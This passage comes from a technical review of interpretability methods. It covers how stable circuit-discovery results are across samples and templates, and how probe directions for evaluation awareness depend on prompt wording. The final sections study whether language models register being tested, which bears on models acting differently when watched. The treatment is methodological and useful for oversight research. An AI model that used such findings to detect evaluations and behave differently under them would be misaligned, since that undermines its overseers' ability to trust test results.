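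Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits may be less stable in larger models, since GPT-2 small did better than the Llama models. The evidence is weak. On new IOI datasets, the base Llama model nearly matched GPT-2 small, at 0.86 against 0.88. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from three discovery sets and reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 in four models, three of which have 3 or 4 billion parameters. Three sets are few, but such high overlaps are hard to reconcile with a general decline in stability as models grow.

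### Why paraphrases look more stable

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than rewording them does. The overall averages don't cover the same tasks, because the paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement. But the gap is wider on the five combinations of model and task that all three averages cover, where the means are 0.43 for bootstrap datasets, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

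Repeated prompts seem unlikely to explain the drop in overlap from 0.86 to 0.39. A bootstrap dataset as large as the original contains on average only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, so its averages are worse estimates of the population means. But all 100 datasets come from the same original and share its errors, so they should differ from each other about as much as fresh datasets of the same size would. This is why the bootstrap can measure sampling variation. It is less dependable for a yes-or-no selection than for an average, but this seems unlikely to cause such a large drop.

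A likelier explanation is that the datasets differ. For IOI, the error of the Llama-Instruct circuit was 0.69 on the original dataset, 0.69 on bootstrap datasets and 0.22 on newly generated ones. For the base Llama model, the errors were 0.65, 0.66 and 0.15. Resampling therefore didn't cause the high error, which was already present with the original prompts. The newly generated prompts gave much better circuits, so the bootstrap and new datasets differ in more than the method of resampling.

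The original and generated datasets may also differ in size, which matters a great deal for overlap. The paper doesn't state how many prompts each contains. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) searched for circuits in image-recognition models and found that the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily as the dataset grew. If the original datasets were smaller than the generated ones, that alone could produce a gap like this.

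A paraphrase usually keeps the original prompt's content, so an edge that scores high on the original will often score high on the paraphrase too. Switching to paraphrases therefore changes the average edge scores less than switching to unrelated prompts would.

The bootstrap figure of 0.561 is good evidence that EAP-IG circuits can depend heavily on the sample. Comparing it with 0.799 provides little evidence that wording matters less than sampling, because the experiment did not hold the datasets constant. The bootstrap also adds no new templates, so 0.561 leaves out some of the variation that matters for a broad claim.

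### Conductance-based scoring

If much of the spread comes from the approximation, a better approximation should give circuits that vary less, without requiring more prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes one called conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how the scoring combines the steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

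Let *a*ₖ be one component of an edge's activation at step *k*, and *g*ₖ the gradient there. With *K* steps, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\quad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, so every step has the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The two methods agree if the activation moves at a constant rate, but it generally doesn't in a neural network.

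Wu and colleagues give a counterexample that needs only three steps:

| Step | Change in activation of edge 1 | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whole path | 5/3 | 2/3 on average | 2/3 |

Edge 1 changes the output by 2/3. Most of its activation change happens in the second step, where the output doesn't respond to it. CEAP adds up the products and gets 2/3, which is correct. EAP-IG multiplies 5/3 by 2/3 and gets 1.11. Edge 2's activation changes by 1 in every step, with a constant gradient of 1/3, and both methods correctly score its effect as 1. So EAP-IG ranks edge 1 above edge 2, although edge 2 has the larger effect. Near the cutoff, this mistake puts the wrong edge in the circuit.

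Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks edges correctly, but integrated gradients can misrank them. A real transformer adds its components' outputs together, but later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

To test stability, they took a dataset of about 10,000 prompts for each task and drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement. They found a circuit for each subsample and averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for many circuit sizes in four models, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, on the same three tasks. CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about equal to it. They plotted overlap against circuit size but didn't summarize the gain as one number. The six pairs come from only four subsamples, so they aren't independent,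 and small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

They ran each template separately because they had found that different templates involve different circuits. The improvement therefore applies only to new fillings of a known template.

CEAP did not consistently produce more faithful circuits. On GPT-2 XL it reached low error with fewer edges for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues also checked faithfulness because a method that returned the same circuit for every task would get a perfect Jaccard index. Their theorem is about ranking edges on one pair of inputs and doesn't cover variance between samples. They believe that better ranking makes the circuits more stable, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it directly.

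### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. On new datasets, four of the eight combinations meet it.

A fixed minimum is much harder for small circuits to meet. The Llama circuits for IOI have about seven edges in the standard setup. If one of seven edges is swapped, the two circuits share 6 of their 8 distinct edges, and the resulting score of 0.75 fails. A 100-edge circuit can have 11 edges swapped and still pass.

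Méloux and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that an unstable set of edges may contain a stable core that produces most of the circuit's effect. In the made-up example, A, B and C appear in both circuits, and only the edges with nearly tied scores differ. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so losing A lowers it as much as losing G.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence for such a core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task: after a sequence like "A B C D" and some unrelated words, the model sees "A B C" again and has to produce "D". They filled the sequences with words of different frequency, from rare to very common, and ran three circuit searches for each of five conditions in each model, which produced 75 circuits. They searched with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those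 that hardly affect the output.

Although the circuits differed between conditions, the models did not seem to handle rare and common words separately. Edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also improved performance on common words, and vice versa. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

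A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Their tests detected the separate mechanisms in these models. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so smaller differences may exist.

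*CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B. With two random draws of example prompts, the circuits for reducing sycophancy had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.97) and changed behaviour by nearly the same amount. The vectors average over many parts of the circuit, so swapping a few edges hardly affects them.

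An unstable circuit may not have a useful core. When Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, scoring and selection methods together for GPT-2 small, 464 edges entered at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Those seven could be central to the mechanism, or they could just be edges that every method happens to rank highly. To find out, a researcher has to measure the faithfulness of the seven alone, on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

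Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, look for a core by repeatedly dropping prompts at random and running the circuit search on the rest. They keep an edge if nearly all runs select it, exclude it if nearly all reject it, and otherwise leave it undecided. With EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, this gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges and equal or better accuracy.

The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee that the decided edges won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* prompts, where

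$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here *p* is the chance of dropping each prompt and τ is the share of runs that must agree. If *p* and τ are both 0.9, *r* is 4. This protects a circuit against a few odd prompts in the dataset, but the guarantee does not extend to a fresh sample, in which every prompt may be new.

Whether an overlap below 0.8 matters depends on the claim. If a paper names particular edges as the mechanism, those edges need to reappear when prompts are resampled, and a low overlap is direct evidence against the claim. If the claim is only about a core of the circuit, how often each edge was selected and how well the core performs alone are more useful to report. A low overall Jaccard index is then a reason to look closer, but isn't enough by itself to reject the claim.

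### Instability and non-identifiability

A circuit can also fail to be unique because several different circuits satisfy the criteria equally well. This problem, called non-identifiability, would remain even with unlimited prompts. More prompts do reduce instability, which is when the same method returns different circuits for different samples.

In 2025, Méloux and co-authors demonstrated non-identifiability in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every possible explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

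In the Llama-Instruct experiments on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the scoring method, the way of combining scores across prompts, or the type of ablation. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), and their errors were 0.19 and 0.20. Resampling can't explain the difference between the circuits, because the prompts stayed the same. The similar errors don't prove that the circuits work in the same way, since they may fail on different prompts.

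Either problem can occur without the other. If two attention heads are interchangeable and the scoring method always scores the first slightly higher, every sample will give the same circuit, with a Jaccard index of 1, and the equally good circuit through the second head will never appear. In the made-up example, by contrast, the selection rule has one right answer, A to E, but small samples miss it.

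For GPT-2 small, the Jaccard values clustered around several separate levels. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search settles on a few distinct solutions, which would suggest non-identifiability. Near-ties between edges can also produce this pattern. If edges D, E, F and G were exactly tied for the last two places, any two circuits would have both, one or neither of their last two edges in common, so the Jaccard index could only be 1, 0.67 or 0.43.

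Larger samples would help distinguish the explanations. If the clusters merge as the number of prompts grows, sampling caused them. If the search converges on one circuit but a different one does equally well on held-out prompts, the first can be described as a circuit for the task, but not as the only one.

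## Variation that comes from several mechanisms

A random-effects analysis treats the effects for different templates as scattered around a single mean, usually in a bell curve. This is reasonable if the language model uses the same mechanism on every template and the effect varies only in strength. If the model uses one mechanism on some templates and another on the rest, the effects form separate clusters, and the mean can fall in the gap between them.

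### An average that describes no prompt

Suppose a researcher patches one attention head on 20 templates. On ten of them, the language model relies on that head, and the patching effect is about 0.8. On the other ten, the model uses a different mechanism, and the effect is about 0. Within each group, the effect varies across templates with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

| Quantity | Random-effects analysis | Actual templates |
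|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.40 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.59) | None is near 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.05 within each group |
| Share of templates with an effect between 0.2 and 0.6 | 37% | 0% |
| Effect in a new template | −0.49 to 1.29 | About 0 or about 0.8 |

The confidence interval is correct for the average over an even mixture of the two groups, but testing more templates only narrows it around a value that doesn't describe any template. A Bayesian hierarchical model can make the estimate for a template with few prompts worse by pulling it towards 0.40.

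Circuit searches average edge scores, so they have the same problem. Say half the prompts depend on edges A and B, and the other half on C and D. Each of these four edges scores 0.8 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.4. A fifth edge, E, scores 0.1 on every prompt. A search for the top four edges therefore returns A, B, C and D. This circuit is faithful on every prompt, although the model uses only half of it on any given prompt.

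### One circuit for two tasks

To see whether real circuit searches merge mechanisms like this, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks. In the arithmetic task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box ("The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C"), and the model has to output the contents of one box.

They ran EAP-IG on 600 arithmetic prompts, on 600 entity-binding prompts, and on 600 prompts split equally between the tasks, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

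| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than the model with every component ablated. Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high faithfulness would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

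The high size limit probably helps. Llama has about a million edges, so a 5% limit allows roughly 50,000, which is plenty for both mechanisms. A search that keeps only a few dozen edges might have to leave one mechanism out.

The researchers tested ten combinations of language model and task pair with EAP-IG, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. Plain EAP gave the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. One of the two exceptions was the combination in the table. With EAP, Llama's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. So the scoring method can affect whether a search merges two mechanisms or picks one.

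The circuit also depends on the proportion of prompts from each task. When the researchers mixed IOI with another task in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit matched a dedicated IOI circuit once IOI prompts made up 40% of the data. At 30%, it reached 88% of that circuit's faithfulness. A circuit may therefore be missing part of a mechanism that the model uses on only a few prompts.

### 136 pairs of variants

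Few people would study sums and boxes as one task, so it matters more in practice whether an ordinary task also contains several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, arithmetic and sequence completion (continuing a repeated list). They compared only variants that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt mentions two people or three, uses the active or passive voice, or has real names or labels like "Person X".

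They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variant's prompts. The shortfall when a circuit moves from variant *i* to variant *j* is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where *f* is faithfulness, *C* is the circuit found on a variant, and *D* is that variant's set of test prompts.

Because each test set has only 200 prompts, a small shortfall can arise by chance. The researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant by drawing two bootstrap samples of its test prompts and recording how much its own circuit's faithfulness differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the largest was 21.9. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

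| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way | Failures per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 22 of 42 (52%) |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 | 76 of 202 (38%) |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 | 100 of 272 (37%) |

The overall rate of 37% mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. If each task had equal weight, the rate would be about 28%.

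Pairs that share a variant are not independent either. In one set of entity-binding variants, the prompt lists eight objects, and the question is about the first object in one variant, the second in the next, and so on. These eight variants produce 28 pairs for each language model, and each variant appears in seven of them. Treating all 272 directions as independent would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is much too small.

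A single bad circuit can therefore cause many failures. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of three objects scored 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.82 on lists of other lengths. It fell short on all six other lengths, adding six failures to the total. A circuit that does no better on its own prompts than on others is a poor circuit, and its failures elsewhere are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

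The criterion can also miss failures, because it counts only scores that are too low. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight passed on lists of two with a score of 1.98, almost double the full model's effect. The noise floor allows for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, so even a second circuit from the same variant might fall short by more than the floor.

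Of the 93 pairs with a failure, 86 failed in only one direction and 7 failed in both. If each direction had failed independently with a probability of 37%, about 63 pairs would have failed in one direction and 18 in both. One likely reason for the difference is that a circuit for harder prompts often works on easier ones as well. Llama's circuit for IOI sentences with three people scored 0.98 both on those sentences and on sentences with two people, while its circuit for two-person sentences scored only 0.57 on sentences with three.

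The researchers regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Three of the seven compare names with "Person X" labels in IOI, one in each of the three language models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on label prompts, compared with 0.83 for the label circuit. The label circuit scored 0.60 on name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Other cases are marginal, such as an entity-binding shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

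The size of a failure matters as much as the count. The shortfalls in arithmetic were at most 0.03, and two of them counted as failures only because the noise floors for arithmetic are very low. But Qwen's circuit for questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the last, while the circuit dedicated to those questions scored 0.93.

### Templates that share almost no edges

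Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately. They took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, built from templates such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", and scored every edge in GPT-2 small on each one. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template on the IOI task and in Pythia-160M.

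A circuit found on one template can reverse the model's preference on another. For the prompt "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. When the researchers kept only the circuit they had found for "The senators like to watch television shows and", the wrong form's probability was higher by 0.22. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

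Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because researchers can't test the countless forms a task can take. They add that changing a known circuit may not control the language model's behaviour on unseen templates. The warning about unseen templates is well founded, but the broader conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Many templates can share a circuit, and the agreement templates formed only two main groups. If nearly all new templates fell into a known group, a short list of circuits would cover the task.

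The researchers also tested a possible remedy. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues had trained transformers on computer code with most of the weights set to zero, and these sparse models had smaller circuits for each task. A smaller circuit could mean that the model had merged several template circuits into one. Wu and colleagues checked this on two Python tasks: choosing the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, and continuing correctly after `else` or `elif`. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates:

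| Model | Quotation marks | `else` and `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but on the quotation-mark task even the sparsest model had less overlap than the dense one. Overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, so the extra overlap may come from edges that serve many purposes rather than from a single algorithm for each task. Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

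### Two ways to find the receiver

A split between groups of prompts is more convincing when someone can explain it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also traces a circuit for each prompt, using IOI sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided cleanly by whether the sentence names the giver or the receiver first, but not clearly by which of the 15 wordings it used. In Pythia-160M, they divided mainly by wording, so a grouping that fits one model may not fit another.

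The same attention head in GPT-2 small copies the answer whether the receiver is named first or second, but it gets different signals in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four other heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the receiver is named first, that cue doesn't help, and the head uses more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

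A list of components would not show this difference, since the copying head belongs to both circuits. The difference may also explain part of the template effect that Wu and colleagues saw in IOI, because they count the two name orders as separate templates.

### Why paraphrases can still look stable

Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of about 0.8 between circuits when they paraphrased the prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, so both results can be right.

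In the invented example, every dataset with an even mixture of the two groups gives the circuit A, B, C, D, so the circuits from any two such datasets have a Jaccard index of 1. The circuits from two single prompts in different groups have a Jaccard index of 0. If the paraphrased datasets contained similar mixtures of prompts, their averages could be stable even though individual prompts used different circuits.

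The two studies also differ in their tasks. The near-zero overlap comes from subject–verb agreement, the only task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Their agreement prompts were simple noun phrases, whereas Wu and colleagues' templates include relative clauses and other structures that change which noun the verb must agree with.

A paraphrase may change less than a new template does. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines language models that rate or classify text. Rewording the instruction changed their circuits about as much as resampling the data did. In one case, the circuits before and after rewording had a Jaccard index of 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the same data. Rewording the instruction and also renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt lowered the overlap by a further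 10 to 25 percentage points.

The measured overlap between prompts' mechanisms also depends on what researchers count. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two prompting styles and reports that they share an average of 73% of one type of task-related attention head. This is good evidence that the styles share some parts, but two prompts can use the same heads and still differ in the edges between them.

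Even prompts from different tasks may share components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were very consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it. High component overlap between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that they use the same mechanism, unless the overlap with unrelated tasks is clearly lower.

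### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose separating the prompts before the circuit search averages their scores, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version has four steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each set to 20 numbers and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
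4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

In all three language models, the procedure separated mixtures of different tasks into clusters that each contained prompts from a single task, without using the task labels. In GPT-2 small, each cluster's circuit worked mainly on its own task, whereas circuits from random splits of the same data worked about equally well on both tasks.

Results within a single task were weaker. Seven pairs of variants failed to transfer both ways. The cluster circuits clearly separated the variants in four of these pairs, and random splits showed a boundary in two. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know. They did this because their automatic rule typically returned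 ten clusters when there were only two or three variants.

If researchers already know what distinguishes the groups, they can include it in the statistical analysis as a fixed effect:

$$y_{ti} = \mu + \gamma g_t + a_t + b_{ti}$$

Here *g* is 0 for templates of one type and 1 for the other, and γ is the difference between the types. *a* and *b* are the template and item terms from before, with *a* now measured within each type. In the invented patching example, including template type reduces the standard deviation between templates from 0.41 to 0.05. It also replaces the overall average of 0.40, which describes neither type, with an average for each type, about 0.8 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.016.

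The fixed effect can be numerical instead of a yes-or-no category. In Qwen, the overlap between entity-binding circuits fell steadily with the distance between the positions they handled, from 0.60 or more for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last. A gradual decline like this suggests a numerical predictor, such as distance, rather than two groups.

Researchers can also narrow the claim. A dataset with one name order can support the claim that GPT-2 small uses this circuit when the sentence names the receiver first, though this is less impressive than a claim about indirect objects in general. If researchers keep the broader claim, they should at least show the distribution of effects across templates. In the patching example, a histogram would have revealed the two groups that a mean and standard deviation would have hidden.

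### Clusters as hypotheses

Looking for groups in the data can produce groups that aren't real, because a clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for. Splitting a normal distribution at its mean gives two halves whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. With ten templates in each half, a t-test would make this difference look highly significant, although there is only one group. So a researcher who found the groups by looking at the scores can't use the same scores to show that the groups differ.

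Even real clusters may not be separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues describe their clusters as hypotheses, since the clustering relies on approximate edge scores that may not reflect how the language model works. Prompts with similar wording could also get similar scores for reasons that have little to do with how the language model finds the answer. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiment, circuits differed without any sign of separate mechanisms.

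New templates provide a better test. Before running them, the researcher predicts which group each one belongs to and which circuit should work on it. The researcher can also ablate the edges found only in one group's circuit. If the model uses different mechanisms for the two groups, this should harm performance mainly on that group's prompts. If it harms performance equally on both groups, the case for two mechanisms is weak, even if the scores separate clearly.

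## Probe directions and steering vectors that depend on wording

A probe direction is an average, with no cutoff at which nearly tied edges can swap places, so it hardly moves when researchers resample the items within one wrapper. But changing the wrapper can move it a lot, and a large dataset that uses only one wrapper won't reveal this.

### From two averages to a score

For evaluation awareness (whether a model registers that someone is testing it), the probe direction is the difference between two mean activations:

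$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{evaluation}} - \bar{a}_{\text{deployment}}$$

The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random new evaluation prompt lies further along *d* than a random new deployment prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 means the direction does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) probed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in this way. Two later studies applied the method to many models and got different results on the effect of size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rise with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek,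 2026) tested 11 models and found no such pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC and the 7-billion model the lowest. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

Both studies treat the score as a property of the model, but the two groups of prompts never differ only in the concept. If the evaluation prompts mention supervisors and the deployment prompts mention a waiting customer, the direction also separates supervisors from customers. For evaluation framing *i* and deployment framing *j*, the direction is roughly

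$$d_{ij} = c + e_i - f_j$$

where *c* is common to all wrappers, and *e* and *f* are peculiar to the two framings. Putting more tasks into the same wrapper can't average out *e* and *f*, because every task gets the same framings.

### Thirty-six wrappers for the same tasks

To measure how much this matters, Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and combined them into 36 wrappers around identical task text. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Noël scored each direction on the same 400 items as the two earlier studies. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

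Three of the wrappers share an evaluation framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial. Only the deployment framing differs:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
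| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who picked the first framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with scale, while one who picked the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

Correlations over four points are unreliable. The −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. With four models, a correlation must be beyond ±0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 36 correlations are, about as many as expected by chance. Noël also calculates that if every slope were random noise, there would still be an 83% chance that all six evaluation framings had both positive and negative slopes.

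To test whether the slopes were noise from the choice of scoring items, Noël split the 400 items into random halves and calculated each wrapper's slope on both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the halved number of items. So a wrapper's slope is mostly reproducible for these four models, but four other models of the same sizes might give a different slope with the same wrapper. The experiment is strong evidence that one wrapper can't establish a trend, but weak evidence that any particular wrapper makes scores rise or fall with size.

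### How far the directions move

The directions also depend on the wrapper, which Noël could test in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same wrapper but different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with an average of 0.375, or an angle of about 68 degrees, for two directions from different wrappers.

Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near 0, so 0.375 is a real resemblance. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to the part that all wrappers share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between directions from wrappers that share neither framing, 0.59 if they share the deployment framing, and 0.67 if they share the evaluation framing. The common part may represent evaluation or something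 else that all the evaluation framings share, such as formal language.

Averaging activations over the whole prompt includes the wrapper's words, but this isn't the main reason the direction depends on the wrapper. When Noël repeated the comparison using only the last token of each prompt, the cosine was 0.352 between wrappers, compared with 0.984 within a wrapper.

The near-perfect agreement within a wrapper is partly a result of the design. The task text is identical on both sides, so most of it cancels in the subtraction, and the direction from a single task already has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full one. In Manek's contrasts, the questions themselves vary, and the same measurement with one item gave only 0.138. High agreement between item halves can therefore mean that the items hardly affect the result, and is not evidence that the direction captures the concept.

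### What the score measures

Noël also divided the variance in the scores among models, wrappers, items and their combinations. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The wrapper-model interaction was 13.4 times as large as the item-model interaction, so different wrappers rank the models differently. The smallest model scored highest under 11 wrappers and the largest under 14. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects real differences between the models, is 0.018 for a comparison using a single wrapper.

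The models may be similar. Manek's published scores for these four models span 0.102, but after averaging over 36 wrappers the span is 0.023. When real differences are this small, even a modest wrapper effect can change the models' ranking.

The score also depends on choices unrelated to wording, such as whether researchers drop blank tokens, which layers they search, whether they shorten long prompts, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Published descriptions often omit these details. Noël tried 12 combinations that all fit the published description. In a separate analysis, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. Changing only the line endings reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results during the project. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried three chat templates, the formatting that marks who is speaking,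 on one OpenAI model. The developer's default template gave a much higher peak score than the other two.

### A direction with no content

The score is the best result over 24 to 36 layers, and it counts deviations from 0.5 in both directions, so even a meaningless direction will score above zero. To find out how far above, Noël built control directions from the roughly 200 questions in the published contrast set. Each question gives one activation difference, *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*, and the published direction is their average. The control multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

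$$d_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

The control uses the same prompts, layers and scoring as the real direction, but it no longer points consistently from one side of the contrast to the other. A meaningful direction should score higher than the control does on average.

For the four Qwen2.5 models, the floor was between 70% and 116% of Manek's published score. The released code contains two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tested both. One model exceeded its floor by at least two standard deviations with only the first format, and two others did so with only the second. The smallest model had a published score of 0.211 and a floor of 0.148 in one format and 0.206 in the other. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.190, below its floor in both formats.

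The floor is so high partly because the scoring items are easy to tell apart without any notion of evaluation. The evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment items are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "would" for one kind and "write" and "message" for the other. It scored 0.515 with shuffled labels, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. Because the two kinds of text differ in many ways, many arbitrary directions separate them to some extent.

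The word-count result means that a high score on these items is weak evidence of evaluation awareness, because a direction for "multiple-choice question" would also score well. Noël found the same problem in a standard dataset for refusal, the tendency of models to decline harmful requests, where word counts also gave 0.993. The classifier's score on the evaluation-awareness items doesn't mean that it is better than the probe, since it learned from the scoring labels and the probe didn't.

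A raw AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same procedure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes in all six of its models exceed 0.7 at the best layer. In Noël's controls for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, content-free directions reached the equivalent of 0.65 to 0.72. Those baselines don't apply to a different dataset and type of probe, so the newer result needs its own control.

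### Two published claims reanalysed

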